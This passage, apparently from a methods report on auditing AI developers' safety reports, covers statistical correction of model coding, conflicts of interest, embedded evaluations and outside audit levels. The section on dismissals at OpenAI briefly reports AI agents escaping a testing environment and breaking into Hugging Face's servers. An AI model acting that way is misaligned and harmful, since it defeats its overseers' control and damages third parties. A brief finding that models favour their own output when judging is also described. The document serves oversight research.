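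High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) examined an automatic scorer that checks whether chatbots make unsupported claims about films and other things that don't exist. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the question's wording. Those rates come from small groups (1 in 38 and 7 in 21), so the differences could be chance. Stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, where the scorer's results differed by 9.3 points between two wordings, while the reference labels differed by 2.3. Another language model supplied those labels, so they may also contain mistakes.

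Crayton shows that the distortion in a comparison equals the difference between the two groups' net errors, where a group's net error is its false finds minus its misses, as a share of all items. The net error is 2% minus 6%, or −4 points, for developer A and 2% minus 18%, or −16 points, for developer B, and the difference is the 12 points in the table. Equal sensitivity therefore isn't enough for a fair comparison either. If two developers disclose 80% and 40%, a coder with the error rates from the first example (0.80 and 0.95) will measure 65% and 35%, which shrinks a real gap of 40 points to 30. An auditor who plans to rank developers has to measure the coder's errors on each developer's reports.

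### Combining a few human codes with many model codes

Two newer methods use the human codes directly instead of the error rates. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts from the model's answers and adds the average correction that people made in a random sample.

Suppose a model records 40% of 10,000 items as disclosed, and people code a random 200 of them. In those 200, the model missed 19 disclosures and wrongly recorded 5, so its count is 78 and the human count is 92. The difference is 14 in 200, or 7 percentage points, and adding it to the model's 40% gives an estimate of 47%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 52%. The 200 human codes alone would give an interval of 39% to 53%. People would have to code about 410 items to get an interval as narrow as the combined one, so the model's answers on the 9,800 unchecked items add about as much precision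 as 210 more human codes.

The method assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. But if the model is poor, the confidence interval can be wider than the one from human codes alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's answers less weight when they match the human codes poorly.

Design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), lets the auditor have people code some kinds of items more often than others, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of being coded. For example, people could code half of the items recorded as absent and a twentieth of the rest. The method weights each human correction by the number of items it represents, so a correction to an item recorded as absent counts twice. This gives every item a corrected value. A single value can be impossible, such as 1.84 on a scale where 1 means disclosed, but the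 values average out correctly, and the auditor can use them to test, say, whether disclosure has risen over time.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four sets of texts. Both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes. Design-based supervised learning usually came closer to the right answer, but on one set it did worse than ignoring the model, and the researchers could not explain why.

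Both methods also assume the human codes are correct, which is hard to defend for judgments of adequacy. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the second method to two fallible coders and an adjudicator who sees only some of their items. The adjudicator must also see some of the items on which the coders agree, as with any re-checking. In tests, the extended method reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the adjudicated answers.

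### How many items people have to code

In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human-coded items. The 46.7% calculated earlier would have an interval of about 41% to 52% if humans had coded 100 items as disclosed and 100 as absent, even with an unlimited number of model answers.

Comparing developers takes many more coded items. With 200 items for each of two developers, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 8 points, which is small enough to detect a 12-point gap but not a 5-point one. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take over 800 items per developer. Few developers have published that much comparable material, and if the reports contain only a few hundred items, people may as well code all of them. Statistical correction is most useful for averages over thousands of results, such as those in the database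 behind *Evaluation Cards*, and much less useful for ranking six companies.

Rare answers require an even larger sample. If developers disclose an item only 10% of the time, a random sample needs about 1,000 cases to include 100 disclosures.

All these figures are calculated as if items were independent, but errors cluster within a report, for example when its tables are images. The formula for the effective number of coders also applies here. Suppose people code 40 items from each of ten reports, and the errors within a report have a correlation of 0.1. Each report is then worth 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 8 independent items, and the 400 items are worth about 82. Spreading the same number of items over more reports therefore gives more information.

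The interval for a corrected share has to reflect this as well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, resampled whole papers and also varied the sensitivity and specificity each time. With only ten reports, even this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

If the budget is very small, leaving the model out may be the safest choice. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to label texts and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. With 100 human labels and no model, about 10% of tests found an effect that wasn't there, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Correction reduced these false positives but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage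 points. Today's models would presumably do better, although a model's accuracy explained only a small part of the risk of a wrong conclusion in that study.

### What to publish

A developer that disputes a finding should be able to trace it back to a page in its own report. For that, the auditor needs to publish:

- The codebook, with the date of each change.
- The full prompts, including those the auditor tried and dropped.
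- The exact model version, its settings and the dates of use.
- Every answer with the passage behind it, and for each "not disclosed", who searched the document and when.
- Agreement between the human coders for each item, with their original answers, and the model's error counts for each developer.
- A dated list of errata that states whether each correction changed a headline figure.

The dropped prompts matter because the choice of prompt can determine the result. Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no true effect by choosing among their models and a few rewordings of the prompt. They recommend registering the settings in advance and reporting every combination tried.

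Much of the rest is already normal for systematic reviews. The journal Research Synthesis Methods requires papers that evaluate AI tools to include the data, the code, the access dates for commercial models, the share of outputs that people checked and what the team did about errors. Cochrane's template for disclosing AI use, which Flemyng reproduces, also includes the tool's known limitations. A report audit should add an archived copy of each model report, since developers sometimes correct them after publication.

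### When to validate again

Error rates belong to a particular combination of model, prompt, codebook and documents. Crayton counts a change to any of these, or to the way the team samples and rates its test cases, as a new validation problem. The amount of new human work depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run it on the existing human-coded sample and recalculate the error rates |
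| New prompt, written after seeing the test results | Have people code new test documents |
| New codebook rule | Have people recode the affected items, then rerun the model |
| New developer or report format | Have people code a sample of the new reports |

A new model version is the most common change and usually the easiest to deal with, because the human answers stay valid. But if the auditor has published those answers, the new model may have been trained on them. Research Synthesis Methods requires authors to disclose that risk and to estimate performance on data that the model is unlikely to have been trained on. For an audit, this means adding a few reports published after the model's training cutoff.

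Providers can also update a model without changing its name. An auditor can guard against this by choosing a dated version where one exists and rerunning the same few dozen items at the start of each batch. If the answers change more than they normally do between runs, the extraction should stop until someone has repeated the validation.

The auditor also needs to use the same model version for every report in a comparison. If the auditor uses an older version with a sensitivity of 0.70 for the 2025 reports and a newer one with a sensitivity of 0.90 for the 2026 reports, disclosure will appear to rise from 44% to 56% when the true rate is 60% in both years.

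## Independence from the developer

Double independent extraction stops two coders from influencing each other, but it doesn't make them independent of anyone else. Two OpenAI employees could extract data from OpenAI's own report, follow the procedure perfectly and reach a kappa of 0.9. People who ask whether an audit was independent usually also want to know whether the auditors were independent of the developer.

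| Who should be independent | Of whom | What systematic reviewers do | Problem in a report audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each coder | The other coder | Extract separately, then compare | Two models can share mistakes |
| The coders | The document's authors | Keep researchers from extracting data from their own trials | Outside testers often contribute to the reports they would be good at auditing |
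| The reading model | The company under review | Have no rule, because drug companies don't supply the readers | Some of the best reading models come from the developers under audit |
| The auditor's money and access | The company under review | Refuse industry funding | Developers decide who sees unpublished material |

### Cochrane's rules on conflicts of interest

Cochrane's policy (2020) bars any company with a financial interest in a review's topic from directly funding or producing the review. Anyone who worked for such a company in the 36 months before the team registered the review cannot be an author. Up to a third of the team may have smaller ties, such as consulting fees or shares, but the first and last authors may not. Authors must declare non-financial interests, such as opinions they have published on the topic, but can still take part. Cochrane kept these rules when it reorganized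 the policy in 2025.

Researchers who worked on a trial may help write a review that includes it, but they can't decide whether the trial is eligible, extract its data or judge its risk of bias. In a Cochrane survey, 67% of respondents accepted this kind of arrangement. One reason for the rule is that researchers have a reputation to protect, and another is that they remember details the article leaves out and may fill in the extraction form from memory. The second reason matters more in a report audit, where a coder who already knows how many times the developer ran a test could easily miss that the report omits the number.

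SecureBio, for example, tested versions of GPT-5.5 before release. Its staff would be well qualified to code the biological sections of most model reports, but under Cochrane's rule someone else would have to extract the items about SecureBio's own tests.

Claude reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments in two of the company's 2026 documents. Under Cochrane's rule, a person who had done that could not extract data from those documents for a Cochrane review. Cochrane wrote the rule for people, but an auditor could apply the same principle to language models by giving Anthropic's reports to another company's model.

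### What industry money does to reviews

*Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) combined ten studies that compared reviews with and without financial conflicts. Reviews with conflicts reached favorable conclusions about twice as often (risk ratio 1.98, 95% interval 1.26 to 3.11). The paper found no clear difference in the results themselves, though only two small studies had compared them. Hansen and colleagues rated eight of the ten studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the two groups of reviews may have differed in other ways.

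Comparing reviews of the same drugs reduces that problem. In *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses*, Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche paired reviews of the same two drugs for the same disease, published within two years of each other. All seven industry-supported reviews that drew a conclusion recommended the newer drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did, although the estimated effects were similar on average.

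Checking who paid for a review doesn't catch every conflict. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* looked at reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Five reviews reached favorable conclusions despite unfavorable results. Authors with financial ties to the food industry wrote all five, but industry sponsored none of them. Conflicts can also bias a review against a product. Four reviews by authors with such ties reached unfavorable conclusions, and competitors of the sweetener industry had funded all four.

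If AI audits work the same way, an auditor with a conflict of interest will probably copy the number of test questions correctly but be generous in judging whether a description is "sufficient" or what the gaps mean. The people who make those judgments and write the conclusions therefore need the strictest rules.

### When a model reads its maker's report

A model could favor a report because the text resembles its own writing, or because the report carries its developer's name. Epoch AI reported something like the first in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), where models given tasks from Epoch AI's own work preferred their own output to better human work. The models were judging quality, so the result is a reason for caution about items such as "Is the reasoning clear enough to check?" It shows little about whether a model would copy a score correctly.

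Evidence that models favor their makers is weaker. Haverals and Martin showed that a label can change a model's preference between two passages, but their labels named human and AI authors, not companies. Zhu used Claude to code several safety frameworks, including Anthropic's, but no other company's model coded the same commitments.

A proper test would have models from several developers read reports from several developers, and would compare all their answers with a human reference standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that three models make the following mistakes on items the reports do not contain.

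| Missing items wrongly marked as reported | In Anthropic's reports | In OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | 12% | 5% |
| OpenAI's model | 9% | 8% |
| Google's model | 9% | 5% |

Google published neither set of reports, and its model's error rate is four points higher on Anthropic's reports than on OpenAI's. Anthropic's reports may be harder to read. The gap for Anthropic's model is seven points, so only the three points beyond Google's gap suggest favoritism. OpenAI's model also favors its maker by three points, because its gap is one point when it should have been four. Testing OpenAI's model alone would have missed this, since it makes slightly more mistakes in Anthropic's favor than in OpenAI's.

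Detecting a bias this small takes a lot of material. With 1,200 missing items from each developer, the margin of error on either three-point estimate would be about three points if the models' errors were independent. If their errors were correlated at 0.42, the level Hossain and colleagues found between leading models from different companies, about 700 items would give the same margin. Few developers have published enough material for either sample, so a realistic test could rule out only a large bias.

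An easier test is to give the model the same report twice, once with the developer's name and product names replaced by a competitor's. The text is equally difficult both times, so any consistent difference in the extracted data beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the names. The model may still recognize a well-known report, and the test cannot detect a preference for the model's own writing style.

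Until someone runs such tests, auditors can leave each model out of the vote on its maker's reports. This guards against favoritism but not against mistakes the models share. When auditors use a model hosted by a developer, their prompts, and perhaps their draft findings, pass through that company's servers. They can avoid this by running an open model on their own computers, if it is accurate enough.

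### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, says it sets requirements for access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information. For example, SecureBio accepts no money that depends on its results and states in each public report whether the developer paid.

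*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out gaps in the standard's conflict-of-interest rules. The table compares some of these rules with Cochrane's policy.

| Situation | AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman | Cochrane |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator works for the company during the evaluation | The checklist has a question about it | Cannot be an author |
| An evaluator left the company last year | No specific question | Cannot be an author |
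| An evaluator is discussing a job with the company | No specific question | Not on the list of conflicts either |
| A competitor funds or controls the evaluator | Must disclose shares held by the competitor, but no express ban on control | Treats competitors' money like the company's own |

One of the evaluators in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate. METR disclosed the talks itself, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts. But the checklist had no question about job offers, and a checklist is most useful for conflicts that people might not think to mention.

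The competitor rule matters because the leading developers invest in the same small group of evaluators. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organizations that would assess OpenAI from the inside. Bak-Coleman cites no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but the sweetener reviews show that a competitor's funding can also bias conclusions.

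Charitable funding doesn't guarantee an auditor's independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members depend on donors and staff with close ties to the AI industry. An auditor should therefore disclose its donors' names and their holdings in AI companies.

### Access on the developer's terms

An evaluator who needs unpublished material can be formally independent and still depend on the developer for future access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this dependence. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) show how it can arise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have staff inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December to study the company's alignment tests. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

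OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and sees the report before publication. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organizations intend to run a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. This gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report.

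The agreement also has safeguards. Transluce controls the text of its report and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with six staff in which Apollo had a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

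These terms fall short of what the evaluators asked for. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, called for access equal to that of highly privileged employees and for any redactions to be temporary and made only on limited grounds. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, acknowledges that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access.

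Auditors who read only published reports don't face this problem, because they have no access for a developer to withdraw. However, they also can't see what that access would have shown them.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit, each with deeper access and stricter rules on independence than the last. Several of its authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

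| Level and duration | What auditors can use | What they can detect | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documentation | Ordinary conflict disclosures |
| 2, months | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Cooling-off periods, several sources of income, disclosed terms |
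| 3, several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Most concealment, and large secret training runs | Payment from someone other than the developer |
| 4, continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several teams, probably with government involvement |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

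Cochrane bans industry money for every review, however small. This scheme bars developers from paying the auditor only at the third level and above, so the company under audit could still pay for every audit that was feasible in January. A report audit draws on less information than an audit at any of the four levels, but it is cheap enough to do without the developer's money.

### Letting the developer comment

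Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Reed and colleagues gave developers that chance in their STREAM audit. Because developers mostly object to mistakes that count against them, their comments can make a correct total too favorable.

Suppose a report contains 60 of the 100 items on a form. The coders miss 6 of them and wrongly mark 6 others as reported, so they record the correct total of 60. The developer objects to the 6 missed items, and the auditor accepts every objection and records 66. Fewer answers are now wrong, but the total is 6 too high. A competitor that published an identical report but never replied would still have 60, and would appear less open. The auditor can correct for this by checking a random sample of each developer's items marked as reported, whether or not the developer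 replied.

The developer can also use the comment period to apply pressure by delaying, disputing the wording of a conclusion, hinting at legal action or reminding an evaluator about future access. To limit this, the auditor can send only the extracted answers and their supporting passages, not the ranking or conclusions, and give every developer the same deadline. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential information for redaction but does not let them hide unfavorable results.

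The auditor should publish every objection with the decision and the reason for it. These invented examples cover the most likely kinds.

| Developer's objection | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The number of runs is on page 187." | Change to "reported" | The passage is in the archived copy |
| "We ran the test five times but left that out." | Keep "not reported" | The audit covers what the report contained |
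| "We added the figure yesterday." | Keep the answer for the old version | The new version gets its own entry |
| "Our description is detailed enough." | Send to an adjudicator who does not know who objected | The answer depends on how the codebook defines "detailed enough" |

If an objection of the last kind leads the auditor to change the codebook, the coders have to recode that item for every developer. Otherwise the developer that objected would be coded under a different rule from the rest. Each log entry should also include the date, the name of the person who made the decision, and the original answer, so that readers can calculate the results with and without the developers' comments.

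### The dismissals at OpenAI

*Frontier AI Auditing* includes staff interviews at every level, so evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made this dependence a public issue. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

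On October 9, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

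The public statements do not show which account is right. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff share with an outside evaluator, and staff can break them. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, employees who can't tell what they are allowed to share may say less. In its September letter, the forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and for protection of evaluators against retaliation, but does not mention protecting employees who talk to evaluators. An agreement for an embedded audit should state in writing what employees may discuss, and with whom.

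### Legal duties on outside evaluation

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, does not require an outside evaluation. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Auditors can still treat this disclosure as a well-defined data item, since it should be in every large developer's report.

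The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. A developer is exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, in which case it must take the extra uncertainty into account. It must justify using either exception in the report it sends to the EU's AI Office. The developer normally still chooses the evaluator, so the definition of "independent" matters a lot. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarizes a workshop the AI Office held on that question.

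The European Commission can also evaluate models itself under the EU's AI Act. In an April comment on draft rules for these evaluations, the Future of Life Institute (2026) noted that the draft would let the Commission demand the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and every level of access that the developer's employees have. This access is much closer to what the evaluators requested in September than the pilots were, and it would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

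According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### The case for an audit from inside

An evaluator with full access might well learn more in an afternoon than two careful coders could from the published report. If a developer doesn't give the number of runs, the coders can only enter "not reported", while the evaluator can look it up in the logs. The evaluator can also see tests that the developer ran but left out of the report. Brundage and colleagues list cherry-picking among the things an audit can detect at the second level, but not at the first. Even the developers' own Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can help confirm a company's safety claims.

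Better access is a strong argument for accepting some loss of independence when the goal is to find out how dangerous a model is. An evaluator who has read the logs, but whose staff needed OpenAI's approval, may be a better source than an auditor who has no ties to the developer but has only a PDF of the safety report. Good access can also give an evaluator a kind of independence, because it makes them harder to mislead.

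The argument is weaker when the question is what the developer told the public, because inside knowledge is then a handicap. Someone who knows that the testers ran five attempts may read "standard settings" as disclosing that number, but an ordinary reader couldn't learn it from the phrase.

The two kinds of audit can be combined if the coders first complete the report audit from the published text, without talking to the evaluators inside the company. The auditor then gives those evaluators the list of items marked "not reported", and they record separately which answers exist internally and whether the developer let them look. This would distinguish a developer that never ran a check from one that ran it but did not publish the result. The reviews of drugs and sweeteners suggest that the outside team should write the conclusions, because conflicts of interest seem to affect conclusions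 more than numbers.

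## What an accurate extraction does not show

Suppose a developer writes that it ran a biological test five times and that the model scored 40%, below the 60% that would have raised concern. Two people and a language model all record this correctly. The auditor now knows what the developer wrote, but not whether it ran the test twelve times and reported the five lowest scores, or left out another test on which the model did better. The auditor also doesn't know whether scoring 40% on this test is any reason to think the model is safe. The Evaluation Cards guide for policymakers calls a company's score on a safety benchmark "a claim, not an audited fact".

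Systematic reviewers have the same problem with drug trials, and they deal with it in separate steps.

### Judging the trial as well as the article

In the invented anxiety trial, a coder could correctly copy the drug group's mean as either 14.2 or 13.1. The 13.1 comes from a table that leaves out people who stopped taking the drug. People often stop taking a drug because it isn't helping, so 13.1 probably makes the drug look better than it is.

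Cochrane reviewers look for such problems when they assess risk of bias, the risk that flaws in a trial distorted its result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the current method. For each result, reviewers answer questions about five possible sources of bias: randomization, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and the choice of which result to report. An algorithm turns the answers into a rating of "low", "some concerns" or "high", which reviewers can override if they give a reason.

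Good reporting doesn't lower this risk. Patients in a trial comparing surgery with physiotherapy know which treatment they got, however well the researchers report the trial. In *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, Higgins, Altman and colleagues (2011) advise against scales that add points for how well a trial is reported to points for how well it is conducted, partly for this reason and partly because the weights are hard to justify.

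Poor reporting can also make a good trial look bad. *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* compared journal articles about trials of a painkiller, averaging 13 pages, with the full trial reports, averaging 181. The articles left out so much about the methods that the trials seemed more prone to bias than they were. The full reports showed that the researchers had randomized and masked all of them properly. Similarly, a developer could have run a safety test well even if an audit marks details of its methods "not reported".

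### Comparing results with the plan

Reviewers can't spot a missing result by reading the article more carefully. They need a record of what the researchers planned to measure, and trial registration exists partly to provide one. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) compared 389 articles with the original registrations. In 130 of them (33%), the primary outcome, the main result the trial was meant to produce, had changed. Most often the researchers had dropped the registered outcome or no longer labeled it as primary. This rate is typical. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* reports a median of 31% from a review of 27 such studies.

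Two people identified the changes independently, with a kappa of 0.92, so coders can do this kind of comparison reliably. Trials with a changed outcome reported effects 16% larger on average (17% using one coder's answers and 15% using the other's). But the difference fell to 4% and was no longer significant when Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two groups.

The method needs an early and specific registration. Chen and colleagues started with 559 articles and had to drop 170 because the researchers had never registered the trial, had registered it after it ended, or had not clearly stated a primary outcome.

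### Cochrane's Tamiflu review

Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of the flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir), partly because they believed it prevented complications and hospital admissions. Cochrane's review supported the claim about complications. *Complications* (Cohen, 2009) reports that in July 2009 the Japanese pediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out to Cochrane that this conclusion came from another paper, a 2003 analysis of ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Copying the 2003 paper's figures more carefully would not have let Cochrane check the other eight trials.

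The reviewers asked Roche for its clinical study reports, the long documents that companies prepare for regulators. These contain a trial's protocol, analysis plan and detailed results. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* summarizes an analysis by the German agency IQWiG, in which such reports gave complete information on 90% of the required items, compared with 46% for journal articles.

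*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes how Roche publicly promised in December 2009 to send full reports on the ten trials within days, but over the next year and a half sent only parts of them, about 3,200 pages. Roche objected at various times that another group was already analyzing the data, that the reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement, and that they already had all the detail they needed. The agreement would have barred the reviewers from revealing that it existed. The reviewers got tens of thousands of pages from the European Medicines Agency through a freedom of information request. Roche changed its policy in April 2013.

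By then the reviewers had stopped taking data from journal articles. Their 2014 review, *Regulatory information on trials of oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and zanamivir (Relenza) for influenza*, drew on 107 clinical study reports and more than 160,000 pages of regulatory documents. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 but had no significant effect on hospital admissions or serious complications. About one fewer patient in every 100 treated reported pneumonia, but five trials recorded the diagnosis on a more detailed form, and those showed no significant reduction. No trial had defined pneumonia. About four more people in 100 had nausea and about five more vomited. The reviewers had also found serious adverse events that the trials' published articles did not report.

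The FDA knew about the same trials and had concluded years earlier that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications. It required Roche to say so on the label.

The argument over the drug continued after the review. Roche called the analysis flawed, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending the drug, according to a timeline from CEBM, an Oxford research center whose director co-wrote the review. Other critics replied that the trials mostly enrolled healthy people with mild illness and so provided little evidence about severe flu. Later evidence supports the review on hospital admissions. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, which included about 3,400 more patients than earlier analyses, found that the drug had little or no effect on them.

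The reviewers also rated the risk of bias in 14 of the trials twice, first from the main text of the clinical study reports and then with the appendices. *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) reports that 34 of 62 "low" ratings became "high". This count overstates what the appendices revealed, because in the second round the reviewers could no longer answer "unclear" and had to count a missing detail as high risk. With "unclear" still allowed, 12 of the 62 ratings became "high" and 22 became "unclear". Even the full reports had gaps, since only one of the 14 trials came with a protocol dated before the first participant enrolled.

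### What an AI auditor could use instead

| Source in medicine | Closest counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | The developer's published safety framework | Usually too vague to compare with a result |
| An independent trial | Re-running a public benchmark | Outsiders may lack the same model version or settings |
| A regulator's review | An outside evaluator's own report | The developer often controls access |
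| Clinical study reports | Transcripts and logs of the tests | Mostly private |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published frameworks for how they will test their models for severe risks. A registered trial outcome is much more specific than these frameworks, because it identifies what will be measured and when. An equivalent entry for an AI test would give the test, the model version, the number of attempts and the score that would change the company's decision, and it would be dated before the first run. If those details were dangerous to publish, the developer could deposit them with a government institute and release them later.

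Existing frameworks are a long way from this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve of them a median score of about 18% and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them. Zhu found that companies can also rewrite a framework, sometimes without announcing it. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called recent changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

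Re-running a benchmark is a more direct check, and AI agents may make it cheap. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the main results of machine-learning papers. A language model grades each attempt from the agent's code, commands and output. The project excludes papers whose materials are unavailable, so success would not show that agents can check a developer's private tests. The agents' failures are also hard to interpret. In an earlier round, the grader marked some attempts as blocked by missing materials, but a second reading found a real obstacle in only 3 of 10. An auditor should have a person confirm a failed re-run before using it against a developer.

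Outside evaluators can find problems with a test that re-running it would repeat. For example, SecureBio's harder version of the virology test separated two OpenAI models that had tied on the easier one. Coders can also compare evaluators' full findings with what the developer chose to quote, much as Chen and colleagues compared articles with registrations, but only if the evaluators publish their own reports.

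Transcripts and logs would answer the most questions. A log would show whether the developer ran the test five times or twelve, and a transcript might show that the model failed because a tool crashed. But auditors would see samples of test logs only at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels and above. When Roche refused to provide documents to the Tamiflu reviewers, a regulator already held many of them. An AI auditor usually has no other source if a developer refuses.

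### How many claims outsiders can check

Two studies examined how much an auditor can check using only public documents. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* used a six-field rubric to score the reproducibility of 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 developers, asking whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. An outsider could do so for 21% of the claims, or about 13. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what the developer had used. For example, "Our safest model yet" would fail because it is ambiguous, and "92% on our internal refusal test" would fail because outsiders can't access the test.

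In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule analyzed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, taken from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmark project. The rubric was a three-point scale aligned with principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization.

| Rating | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
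| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

The 21% and 38.1% figures are not comparable, because the studies used different rubrics and different kinds of documents. Neither figure estimates how many claims are true, because a claim's truth does not depend on whether anyone can check it.

It is also unclear how reliable the ratings are. Each paper has one author, and neither abstract mentions a second coder or an agreement figure, although careful people can disagree about what counts as "well supported" or "directly verifiable". Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the well-supported share, almost exactly what one gets by treating all 412 claims as independent. This interval allows only for the choice of claims, not for differences in coding. If a second coder moved a fifth of the in-between claims up to "well supported", the share would be about 46%, outside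 the interval.

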